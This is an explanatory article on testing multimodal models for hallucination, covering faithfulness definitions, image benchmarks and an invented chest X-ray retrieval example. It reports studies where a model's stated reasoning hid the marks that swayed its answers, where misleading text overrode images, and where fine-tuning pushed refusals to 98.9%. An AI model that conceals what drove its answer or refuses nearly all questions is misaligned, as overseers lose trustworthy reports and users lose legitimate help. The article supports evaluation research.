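# Testing whether multimodal models stay faithful to their inputs, and why medical question answering with retrieval is hard to test

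## What does it mean for a model to be faithful to its inputs?

A multimodal language model is a computer program that produces text from a mixture of images, video, sound and writing. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts, search through recordings and comment on medical scans. The models also produce statements that their inputs do not support, such as a mention of a dog that is not in the photograph. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and have built many tests to count them. The tests often count different things, in part because a model's output can match one input and contradict another.

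### The systems and the tests

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of lists of numbers, often by cutting it into small patches (for example, 16 by 16 pixels) and converting each one. A language model converts the words of the question into lists of numbers too, and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A fusion mechanism connects the two so that the image can influence each new token. At every step, the model computes how probable each next token is, given the image and all the text so far. An answer can therefore depend mostly on the text and still read like a description of the image.

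Omni-modal models take video or images, sound and text together. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses separate encoders for sound and pictures, with each step of audio covering about 160 milliseconds. The model receives everything as one sequence, with time stamps written into it as text so that a noise lines up with the video frame it belongs to. The sequence can hold ten hours of audio or 400 seconds of video. But accepting several kinds of input does not guarantee that a model uses them together. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) points out that the pictures alone are enough to answer some questions that test designers meant to require sound.

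Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model answers. In the typical multimodal system that *CrossModalQA* (2026) outlines, a retriever picks candidate items from a collection of texts and images, a reranker refines the choice, and a model writes its answer from the question and the selected items. The survey *Ask in Any Modality* (2025) explains that many systems encode the question and the collection into one shared numerical space and fetch the items nearest the question. These items are chosen because they resemble the question, but they can still be false, out of date or about somebody else.

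A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring answers, so that different models' scores can be compared. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes about 1,500 questions about images. One shows a photograph of a locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. Human annotators listed two essential facts, that the engine is number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and that it dates from 1949. One model named the engine correctly but wrote that its type came out in 1939 and that this unit was built in 1945. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, found that the answer covered one fact and contradicted the other. That verdict depends on the reference the annotators chose and on their reading of "introduced" as referring to this particular engine rather than its type.

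### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's inputs support its statements. It differs from factuality, which is the degree to which those statements are true, whatever the inputs contain. A hallucination is content in an answer that the inputs contradict or don't support.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and factual accuracy with an example. A user supplies a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where the document says they were held. The faithful answer is "Mars", even though it is false. A model that answers "Paris" is right about the world but unfaithful, because it contradicts the document.

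The distinction comes from research on summarising. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles and marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. The paper separates errors that garble the article's content (intrinsic hallucinations) from additions that come from outside it (extrinsic hallucinations). Some additions are correct, as when one system wrote of the "2016" London mayoral election and got the year right although the article didn't give it.

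Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions from outside the article if they are true and improve the summary, which is reasonable for a sports report or a news digest. But they found that more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. They tested the small systems of 2020, so these rates can't be applied to current models. With any model, though, a reader who accepts true additions has to check each one against something other than the source.

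Later authors use these terms differently. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a dispute between researchers who divide errors into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness and those who treat factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Bang and colleagues take the second view, but count a statement as hallucinated if it is inconsistent with either the model's inputs or its training data. Cheng and colleagues use "factuality" both for agreement with a supplied document or image and for knowledge of the world. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHALE*, call both kinds of error hallucinations but test them separately, using twelve aspects of visual perception (such as colour, count and posture) for faithfulness and six domains of knowledge for factuality. The terms in two benchmarks' titles therefore may not show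 whether they measure the same thing.

Faithfulness and factuality are even harder to separate in medicine. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that calls lungs healthy when the X-ray shows the effects of COVID-19. The survey classifies this as a factuality error, caused by a gap in specialist knowledge. By the definitions above, the answer is unfaithful, since the image contradicts it. Both descriptions are partly right, because the evidence is in the image but recognizing it takes medical knowledge. A model can therefore misread its input because it lacks a fact about the world.

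### Claims and sources

To make the definitions usable, break an answer into claims, where a claim is a single statement that a person or program can check by itself. Write the answer as a set *A* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ} and the inputs as a set of sources *S* = {*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ}. For every pair of a claim and a source there are three possible labels:

- supported: someone who accepts the source should accept the claim;
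- contradicted: the source and the claim cannot both be right;
- unsupported: the source does not settle the matter either way.

Deciding between them is called an entailment check. Annotators for the FACTS benchmark make the same decision about sentences and images, using the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test for the first label. An annotator puts "According to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, and asks whether an ordinary hearer would agree with the resulting sentence. The test deliberately leaves open whether the source is right. It also requires the claim to make sense by itself. If a chatbot answers "he was 25 years old" to a question about George Harrison's first solo album, the annotator must expand the sentence to "George Harrison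 was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before comparing it with the source. In a medical answer, this expansion determines which patient a sentence is about.

When a model has more than one source, a test also needs a rule for what happens when they disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that every test of hallucination relies on such a rule, usually without stating it. The paper asks designers to specify a reference world *W* (what counts as true for the task), a view *V* (the part of *W* that the model can see) and a conflict policy *P* (which source takes precedence). Each claim *c* made in response to an input *x* then has a value *T*(*x*, *c*) of true, false or unknown, and an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Unknown claims do not count against the model, so this definition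 is more lenient than the one given earlier, which also treats unsupported claims as hallucinations. The difference can change a score considerably.

### The effusion case

In an invented example, a patient's chest X-ray shows only a small right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A doctor gives the image to a model with retrieval, mentions that the patient has no symptoms, and asks what the X-ray shows and what to do about it. The search returns two texts. One is the report of a different patient with a similar X-ray, which reads "small right effusion, PICC line in place". (A PICC line is a long thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to a large vein near the heart.) The other is a guideline passage that advises doctors to watch small effusions without symptoms rather than drain them. The X-ray is the patient input, and the two texts are the retrieved evidence.

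The model's answer contains four claims. Here is each of them against each source.

| Claim in the answer | This patient's X-ray | The other patient's report | Guideline passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a small right effusion | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A PICC line is in place | Contradicted | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The effusion should be drained | Unsupported | Unsupported | Contradicted |
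| Heart failure is a common cause of effusions | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

In the column for the other patient's report, two claims count as unsupported even though they repeat the report's wording almost exactly. The claims mean "*this* patient has a small right effusion" and "*this* patient has a PICC line", and a report about someone else doesn't support either. A program that compares the sentences without checking which patient they describe would mark both as supported.

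The X-ray contradicts the claim of a PICC line only because the line would be visible on it. An image can rule out only what it would have shown, so a claim about a fever or an allergy would be unsupported rather than contradicted.

The claim about drainage depends on the X-ray and the doctor's question as well as the guideline. The guideline passage applies to small effusions without symptoms. The X-ray shows the size, and the question states that there are no symptoms. If either fact were missing, the claim would be labelled unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues allow for this by letting a claim rest on several parts of a collection at once. Medical advice will usually need that, because a general rule can't be applied to a particular person without facts about them.

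The sentence about heart failure is true, and none of the three sources contains it. It is the "2016" of this answer.

How faithful is the answer, then? The table cannot give a number, because it does not fix which source governs which claim. Four rules, all of them easy to imagine in a real test, give these results:

| Rule | Claims that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any supplied text or image may back any claim, whichever patient it describes | Effusion, PICC line | 2 of 4 |
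| The X-ray governs findings, the guideline governs advice, and background statements need a supplied source | Effusion | 1 of 4 |
| The same, except that general medical knowledge may back background statements | Effusion, heart failure | 2 of 4 |
| Only the X-ray counts, and a claim fails only if the X-ray contradicts it | Effusion, drainage, heart failure | 3 of 4 |

The same answer scores from 1 of 4 to 3 of 4, depending on the rule. The two rules that give 2 of 4 show a worse problem than this spread, because they reach the same score by accepting different claims. Pooling the sources accepts a claim about a tube that this patient does not have, while admitting general knowledge accepts a harmless sentence about heart failure. The lenient rule based only on the X-ray accepts advice to perform a procedure that the guideline advises against. Published scores for RAG systems build on fractions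 of this kind, so readers need to know the rule as well as the score.

For a question like the doctor's, the second and third rules are much easier to defend than the other two. A statement about this patient's body should be based on evidence about this patient, which another patient's report doesn't provide, even if the images are similar. Whether to accept the heart-failure sentence depends on the use. A doctor may find it helpful, but an auditor who wants to trace every sentence to a document has to reject it. The benchmark can resolve this by telling the model in advance whether such sentences are allowed. Prompts in the grounding part of FACTS instruct the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the sentence would fail there even though it is true.

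Even the defensible rules have exceptions. If a nurse's note records that the patient received a PICC line an hour after the X-ray, the note should take precedence over the image. If the guideline is ten years old and practice has changed, advice that follows it is faithful but may be wrong. Liu and colleagues, who mention clinical guidelines as one possible reference, do not think that every task has a single correct order of precedence. They ask only that designers state the order they used. Without that information, "80% faithful" has no definite meaning for an answer based on an image and retrieved texts.

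### Faithful explanations

"Faithful" has a second sense in AI research, and the two are easy to confuse because both come up whenever a model writes out its reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness in this sense is judged by comparing the explanation with the model's reasoning process, not with its inputs.

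Suppose the model in the effusion case writes that there is fluid on the right because the normally sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm looks blunted on the X-ray. The corner is blunted and there is fluid, so the answer is faithful to the image. But suppose the model took "small right effusion" from the other patient's report and would have written the same sentence for a clear X-ray. Then the explanation is unfaithful, although a radiologist who checked it against the image would find nothing to correct. Conversely, a model that writes "a PICC line is in place, as in the retrieved report" may be accurately describing how it arrived at a false claim.

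Something close to that second pattern has appeared in experiments. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B images of coloured polygons with added marks that indicated a wrong colour. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the indicated colour 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its written reasoning never mentioned the marks. When the researchers added a misleading written hint as well, the model mentioned at least one of the two influences far more often but was no better at resisting them, and its errors rose to 49.

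The two senses also need different checks. A person with enough training can judge whether an answer is faithful to the X-ray by comparing the two. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge the faithfulness of an explanation by reading it, since a reader who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Researchers have to intervene instead. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), for example, erases an object from the picture, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasoning had mentioned the object.

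Both senses of faithfulness apply to written reasoning about an image, because a step such as "the corner is blunted" is also a claim about the picture. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) check each such step against the image, and point out that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that the image does not support. Their check tests faithfulness to the input, so a chain of reasoning could pass it at every step and still have had no part in producing the answer.

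## How do benchmarks test answers against an image?

A program can check a claim against a photograph only if somebody has already written down what the photograph shows. The oldest benchmarks take that information from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 common kinds of object, such as people, dogs, chairs and laptops. This makes checking easy, but limits the test to claims that a certain object is in the picture. Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of claim and more difficult conditions, but they rely on generated images, references that people write for each question, or judge models.

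### Counting invented objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to the 80 kinds of object, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then looks for each mentioned object in the list for that photograph and computes two rates:

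CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One captioning system described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. The caption mentions three objects (woman, phone, bench) and one is wrong, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. CHAIRₛ is 1 for this single caption.

The list for each photograph combines the annotators' object labels with captions that people wrote, because each source misses some objects. The labels include dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people who write captions leave many objects out. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source overstated the hallucination rate.

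In their tests, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the system. The usual quality scores often didn't reflect this. One of them, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption resembles the ones people wrote. The caption with the imaginary bench scored 0.87, while a correct caption of the same photograph scored 0.54. Training a system called TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised its score, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

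CHAIR works less well for models that write at length. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". MiniGPT-4's captions were almost five times as long with the second prompt, and the share containing a hallucinated object rose from 9.5% to 31.5%.

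Some of that rise occurs because longer captions mention more objects. If every mention had a 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects would contain an error 14% of the time, and one with twelve objects 46% of the time. But for another model, mPLUG-Owl, the share of mentions that were wrong also rose, from 14.8% to 30.2%, so each mention in its longer captions was more likely to be wrong. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates under both prompts, and its captions were by far the shortest. CHAIR doesn't penalize captions for leaving objects out, so a model can score well by mentioning very few.

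A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt and the length of the captions. Researchers still use the measure. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports both rates for captions of up to 512 tokens that models wrote when asked for a detailed description, so those rates can't be compared with the ones from 2018.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid these problems. Instead of searching a caption for objects, the tester asks about one object at a time, for example "Is there a car in the image?" The most common version uses 500 MSCOCO photographs and six questions for each. Three questions name objects that the annotators marked, so the right answer is yes. The other three name objects that they didn't mark, so the right answer is no. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects:

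- random: any kinds of object that are missing from the photograph;
- popular: the missing kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection;
- adversarial: the missing kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop.

Each method produces 3,000 questions, including the same 1,500 whose answer is yes. Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial versions on a pattern they had seen in captions. Roughly half of the objects that models hallucinated were among the ten most common kinds in MSCOCO. In photographs with a dining table, more than half were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one. A model that has learned which objects appear together can use that knowledge alone to guess, and the adversarial questions penalise such guesses.

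POPE's main score is F1, which can hide a serious bias. Suppose a tester asks about 100 present objects and 100 absent ones, and a model answers like this:

| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| 100 objects that are present | 95 | 5 |
| 100 objects that are absent | 65 | 35 |

The model is right 95 + 35 = 130 times out of 200, so its accuracy is 65%. Its recall (the share of present objects that it reports) is 95%, and its precision (the share of its yes answers that are right) is 95/160, or 59%. F1 combines the last two:

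F1 = 2 × 95 ÷ (2 × 95 + 65 + 5) = 73%

That looks respectable for a model that reports two out of every three absent objects as present. The problem shows in the yes rate, which is 80% (160 of the 200 questions) when the right answer is yes to only half of them. A model with the opposite bias might say yes to 35 of the present objects and 5 of the absent ones. Its accuracy would also be 65%, but its F1 would be only 50%. F1 ignores correct "no" answers, so it favours the model that says yes too often, which is odd for a test of hallucination.

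The early models were more extreme than this example. On the random questions, LLaVA answered yes 95% of the time and had an F1 of 68.7%. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to practically every question and had an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 66.7%, the same scores a program would get by always answering yes.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE, alongside a similar test built on Pascal VOC that asks about one present object and three absent ones per image. Always answering "no" on that second test would be right 75% of the time, so plain accuracy favours a bias towards "no".

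### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its answers from MSCOCO's labels, including their mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the 500 photographs. Among the questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among those whose official answer was no, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people in the background. Most of the ambiguous cases are disagreements about what a word covers, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

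Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open-weight models. With the original labels, the models' average F1 scores had all been between 85.7% and 90.1%, so errors on this scale could easily change their order. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model had said yes to 44% of the original questions, against 54% for the smaller one, and some of its correct or defensible denials had been counted as errors. After the relabelling, its count of missed objects fell from 254 to 78. The original labels had therefore favoured models that readily said yes, the tendency POPE was designed to expose.

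Even with better labels, the test is no longer hard. Many of the 17 models were right on more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects. False alarms on the random questions were so rare that label errors had hidden about half of them. Ovis2-4B, for example, had 24 with the old labels and 49 with the new ones. A high POPE score is now evidence of little more than a model's ability to recognise common objects in ordinary photographs.

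### Several images at once

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, CVPR 2026) extended this kind of test to sets of images. Its benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 questions and 11,732 images. The questions are about whether an object is present, how many there are, what it looks like ("red car") and where it is relative to something else. Some require the model to combine all the images, some to compare two of them, and some to find the one that fits a description. Harder versions use small or half-hidden objects, more images, or questions about absent objects that the scene suggests, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. Because MSCOCO has label errors, Min and colleagues used a re-annotated version and had three people validate every question.

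The average accuracy of 29 models was 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%. Counting was the weakest area, with an average of 25.4%, which is close to guessing. Models also had trouble identifying which image contained something, such as a red car, and averaged 26.7% on these questions.

Adding images lowered scores the most. On easy questions about whether an object was present, GPT-5 scored 91.4%, but with eight images it scored 55.3%. Some drop is expected, because each added image is another chance for error. A model that judged each image correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all eight right only 66% of the time. To account for this, Min and colleagues asked about each image separately and then combined the answers, so that individual mistakes could still add up. Every model did better this way than when it received the images together, so part of the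 drop must come from handling the images jointly. The result also suggests that asking about each image separately is a simple remedy for questions that can be split this way.

### Questions that the image cannot answer

In POPE an object is either there or not, so the "unsupported" label has no role. Zhu, Duan and colleagues, in *MoHoBench*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested only the cases that POPE leaves out. They wrote 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, with the help of several models, and none of the questions can be answered reliably from its image. They fall into four types, which one picture of elephants near water illustrates:

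| Type | Example | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside context | Why have the elephants gathered here? | 3,122 |
| False premise | How do they keep warm in the snow? (There is no snow.) | 2,623 |
| Subjective or philosophical | Does the scene suggest that all living beings are connected? | 3,983 |
| Vague | What colour is the thing behind them? | 2,430 |

The main score is the refusal rate, the share of responses in which the model declines to answer, either outright or by expressing uncertainty. A judge model classifies the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators 91% of the time on a sample. Refusal rates across 28 models averaged 21.3% and ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision.

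The way Zhu and colleagues selected the questions partly explains this. They gave candidate questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three models tried to answer. That is a reasonable way to build a hard test, but it lowers the five models' average refusal rate, because at most two of them had declined any question that was kept. A single model among the five can still refuse often, as Llama-3.2-90B-Vision did. The 21.3% does not estimate how often models in general decline unanswerable questions.

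The average also mixes very different kinds of failure. On a sample of 1,000 questions, five models from the Llama and Qwen families declined 66.6% of those with a false premise, 30.4% of those that needed outside context, 12.2% of the vague ones and 3.5% of the subjective ones. Subjective questions make up a third of the benchmark, but answering them can involve little invention, as when a model agrees that elephants suggest the connectedness of life. Questions with false premises or missing context matter much more for testing faithfulness, and the models did considerably better on those than on the benchmark as a whole.

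It is also easy to train a model to refuse too often. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of honest responses, its refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 98.9%, but the score for its reasons for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Because MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, a program that refused everything would score 100% for refusal. A sound test of refusal has to mix answerable and unanswerable questions, as POPE mixes questions about present and absent objects.

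### Leading prompts and noisy inputs

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ghost-100, a benchmark that measures how models respond when users push for an answer. It has 800 synthetic images in which the thing the user asks about is meant to be missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name, a clock without a legible time, or a speaker at a podium with no microphone. Each image comes with five prompts of increasing force. For the badge, the mildest asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the strongest orders the model to provide it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". The benchmark uses a set of rules to count responses that commit to an unsupported answer, and a judge model to rate how confident and detailed each response is on a scale from 1 to 5.

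Jiang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models of modest size. Stronger prompts usually led to more unsupported answers. From the mildest prompt to the strongest, the rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. But InternVL2.5-8B stayed at about 14% throughout, and Gemma-4-E4B peaked at 13.5% with the middle prompt before dropping to 0.1% with the strongest.

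The prompts differ in more than tone, though the paper treats tone as the only variable. The mildest prompt for a badge is a yes-or-no question, while the next asks for a transcription, which is a different task. For missing objects, the two strongest prompts tell the model to answer PRESENT if it is unsure. A model that does so is following instructions, so it seems wrong to count its answer in the same way as an invented name. Some of the "hallucinated" objects may also be visible in the images. The benchmark's own automated check passed only 717 of the 800 images, and it rejected 22% of those in which a person's behaviour implies an object that should be absent. The results for badges and clocks are more convincing, because none of those prompts tells the model what to answer when it is unsure.

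Yan and colleagues altered the image as well as the prompt. Their benchmark, SHALE, has over 30,000 image-instruction pairs. A text-to-image model generates each picture from a short description, such as a brown toy bear in front of a television, and the same description supplies the correct answer. This avoids photographs that models may have seen in training, though they acknowledge that the scenes are simpler than real ones. They then degraded the picture, wrote misleading text into it, or put a misleading sentence before the question, such as "There seems to be a squirrel in the forest" for a picture of a raccoon. The table gives the average accuracy of 21 models on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

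| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 84.9% |
| Blur, compression or similar damage | 84.5% |
| Different artistic style | 84.0% |
| Noise designed to mislead a visual encoder | 81.6% |
| Misleading text inside the picture | 60.0% |
| Misleading sentence before the question | 51.0% |
| Both kinds of misleading text | 36.9% |

Random guessing would score 38.1%. False statements in text affected scores far more than poor image quality, which made little difference. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that held up best against both kinds of misleading text together, fell from 93.5% to 70.8%.

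These are conflicts between inputs, because the sentence about the squirrel is as much a part of the input as the picture is. As discussed in the previous section, a benchmark needs a rule for such conflicts. SHALE's rule is that the picture takes precedence over the words, which is sensible when the question is what the picture shows. The scores measure how often models follow that rule, and the older open-weight models often didn't.

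Poor image quality can still do less visible harm. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to some of the MoHoBench images, models generally became less likely to decline the unanswerable questions, by up to 8.4 percentage points. Ideally, they would decline more often, because a noisier image supports fewer claims.

### Scoring a whole answer

Most of these tests look at a single claim or a short reply, but models usually give people a paragraph with many claims. FACTS Multimodal, the benchmark with the question about the Mexican locomotive, scores the paragraph as a whole. It has 711 public questions and 811 private ones. The company Kaggle keeps the private set and runs the tests so developers can't tune their models to the answers. In the public set, 46% of the questions ask for a description of the image and 20% ask what something is. The rest cover charts, reasoning, cultural references,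 reading text, counting and a few smaller categories.

For each question, human annotators write a rubric, which is a list of relevant facts. They mark a fact as essential if a satisfactory answer must include it, and as non-essential if it is only useful context. A judge model, which agrees imperfectly with human raters, then gives two verdicts:

- coverage: does the answer include the essential facts?
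- no contradiction: is the answer free of claims that conflict with the rubric, with common knowledge or with the image?

An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a mural by Kay Rosen that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and I in yellow. A model's description included all four essential facts, but it also said that the artist's signature was in white in a corner of the mural. The whole answer failed because this contradicted a non-essential fact in the rubric, which places her name below the mural in black.

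The main strength of the design is that improving an answer on one verdict tends to make it worse on the other. A short answer has few chances to contradict anything but is likely to miss an essential fact, so keeping answers short doesn't work here as it does on CHAIR. A long answer covers more facts but has more chances to contradict something. The coverage requirement may be looser than it sounds, however. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human raters, they converted the share of essential facts covered into a pass or fail at a threshold of one half.

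Among the 15 models with scores published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 46.9%. An answer is accurate if it passes both verdicts, so the published rates also show how the other answers failed. The last three columns below come from subtracting accuracy from the coverage and no-contradiction rates.

| Model | Accurate | Covers the essentials but contradicts something | Contradicts nothing but misses essentials | Fails both |
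|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 16.5% | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

The margin of error on accuracy is about 3.5 points either way, so the order of the first three models means little. They differ more clearly in how they fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essentials in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5, while GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7%, compared with 58.8% for Gemini. Among answers that passed only one of the two verdicts, those from Gemini models usually included a false statement, while those from GPT models more often left something out. Somebody who can check the answer may prefer the fuller one, but a false detail in a medical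 report could easily do more damage than an omission.

The 46.9% accuracy score mixes faithfulness with factuality, because some questions need knowledge that no image contains, such as the genus of a small brown butterfly. It also counts omissions as errors, though they are not hallucinations. The score therefore does not show that the model misdescribed more than half of the images. The no-contradiction rate measures hallucination more closely, but it misses any unsupported claim that the judge has no evidence against.

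When Google DeepMind announced its four-part benchmark in *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), it noted that scores were generally lowest on the multimodal part. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46.1% there, compared with 69.0% when answering from a supplied document, 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with a search tool. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* in March that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the memory and search parts with higher scores of 78.9% and 85.6%. Neither part tests answers about images, so these gains don't show whether multimodal scores also rose. The December 2025 figures shouldn't be taken to describe the models of late 2026.

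## Why is a claim harder to check against an image or a sound than against a text?

Scoring a whole answer means checking each statement in it against the evidence. If the evidence is a document, the checker can compare a sentence from the answer with a sentence from the source. An image or a recording has no sentences, so the checker first has to work out what is in it. In most benchmarks the checker is itself a multimodal model, and it makes mistakes often enough to change published scores considerably.

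### The usual procedure

In a typical automatic check, a language model splits the answer into self-contained claims, and a judge model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The answer counts as supported if all its claims are supported, contradicted if any claim is contradicted, and undecided otherwise.

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested this on SNLI-VE, a dataset that pairs photographs with short sentences and gives the correct label for each pair. The study used two small vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. On 17,901 test sentences, judging each claim separately corrected 468 errors the models made when judging whole sentences, but introduced 644 new ones.

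Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove information that the checker needs. For example, the test sentence "Two girls are handing out literature and balloons" splits into one claim about two girls with literature and another about two girls with balloons. In a photograph of four girls, each claim could be true of a different pair even though the original sentence would be false. When Vethiappan and colleagues showed the models all the claims together, as parts of one sentence, the loss disappeared, but accuracy was hardly better than without splitting (75.7% against 75.4%).

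The best system collected twelve judgements per sentence, combined them with a small trained classifier, and reached 80.3%. Sentences that the photograph neither supports nor contradicts were still the hardest, and the system recognised only 68% of them. It rarely confused supported sentences with contradicted ones. Most of its errors were in judging whether the photograph gave enough information to decide, which is a serious weakness if unsupported claims count as hallucinations.

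### What makes images difficult

A checker comparing a claim with a text can quote the passage it relied on, and a second reader can confirm the quotation. The nearest equivalent for an image is a box drawn around a region. The box shows where the evidence should be, but two people can agree on a box over the lower corner of a lung and still disagree about whether the image shows fluid there.

Claims about images also mix observation with inference. "The man is rushing to work" combines something visible (he is running with a briefcase) with a guess about why. *IntroConformal* (2026) prompts the model that splits answers into claims to leave out interpretive ones that the image alone can't verify, such as "a serene backdrop", and to remove hedges such as "possibly" and "appears to". Both rules make checking easier, but they change what the test measures. In the effusion case, the first would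 probably remove the advice to drain the fluid, which is the most dangerous sentence in the answer. The second turns "there may be a small effusion" into "there is a small effusion", so a model that expressed reasonable doubt gets the same score as one that was certain.

Words of degree, such as "small", are hard to check against an image even when everyone agrees on what is visible. If a written report contains the phrase "small effusion", a checker can match the answer to it. But an X-ray shows fluid up to a certain height, and someone has to decide where "small" stops and "moderate" starts. Two competent radiologists may decide differently, so a judge model that disagrees with a human label on a borderline case is not necessarily wrong. A benchmark can reduce the problem by accepting a range of terms or asking for a measurement.

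It is even harder to check that something is absent from an image. A checker can confirm that a patient has no PICC line by finding "no PICC line" in a report. To confirm it from an X-ray, the checker has to look everywhere the line could run and be able to recognise one. Often an image contradicts a claim by showing something else. For example, the photograph paired with the SNLI-VE sentence "A skater is being photographed" shows a person in mid-air on a bicycle. Vethiappan and colleagues had their system name the visible evidence for its labels, then looked for that evidence among the objects that human annotators had marked in the photographs. They found a match for 87% of the sentences labelled supported but only 77% of those labelled contradicted. They attribute the gap to contradictions that concern an absent object or a wrong detail.

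A judge model may also make the same visual mistakes as the model it scores. If both have learned that keyboards usually accompany laptops, the judge may confirm a keyboard that isn't in the image. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that misread an image and therefore score a visually wrong answer at least as highly as the right one. In its experiments, existing judges reliably rejected a wrong answer only when its written reasoning was corrupted too. Such judges are therefore likely to pass a fluent answer with a single visual error.

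### Sound and video

To check a claim against a recording, the checker has to find the right moment as well as interpret it. A claim that an alarm rings before a man opens a door depends on a sound, a picture and the order in which they occur. A claim that a speaker never mentions the price can be confirmed only by checking the whole recording. A checker that samples only some of a video's frames can miss a brief event and wrongly conclude that it didn't happen.

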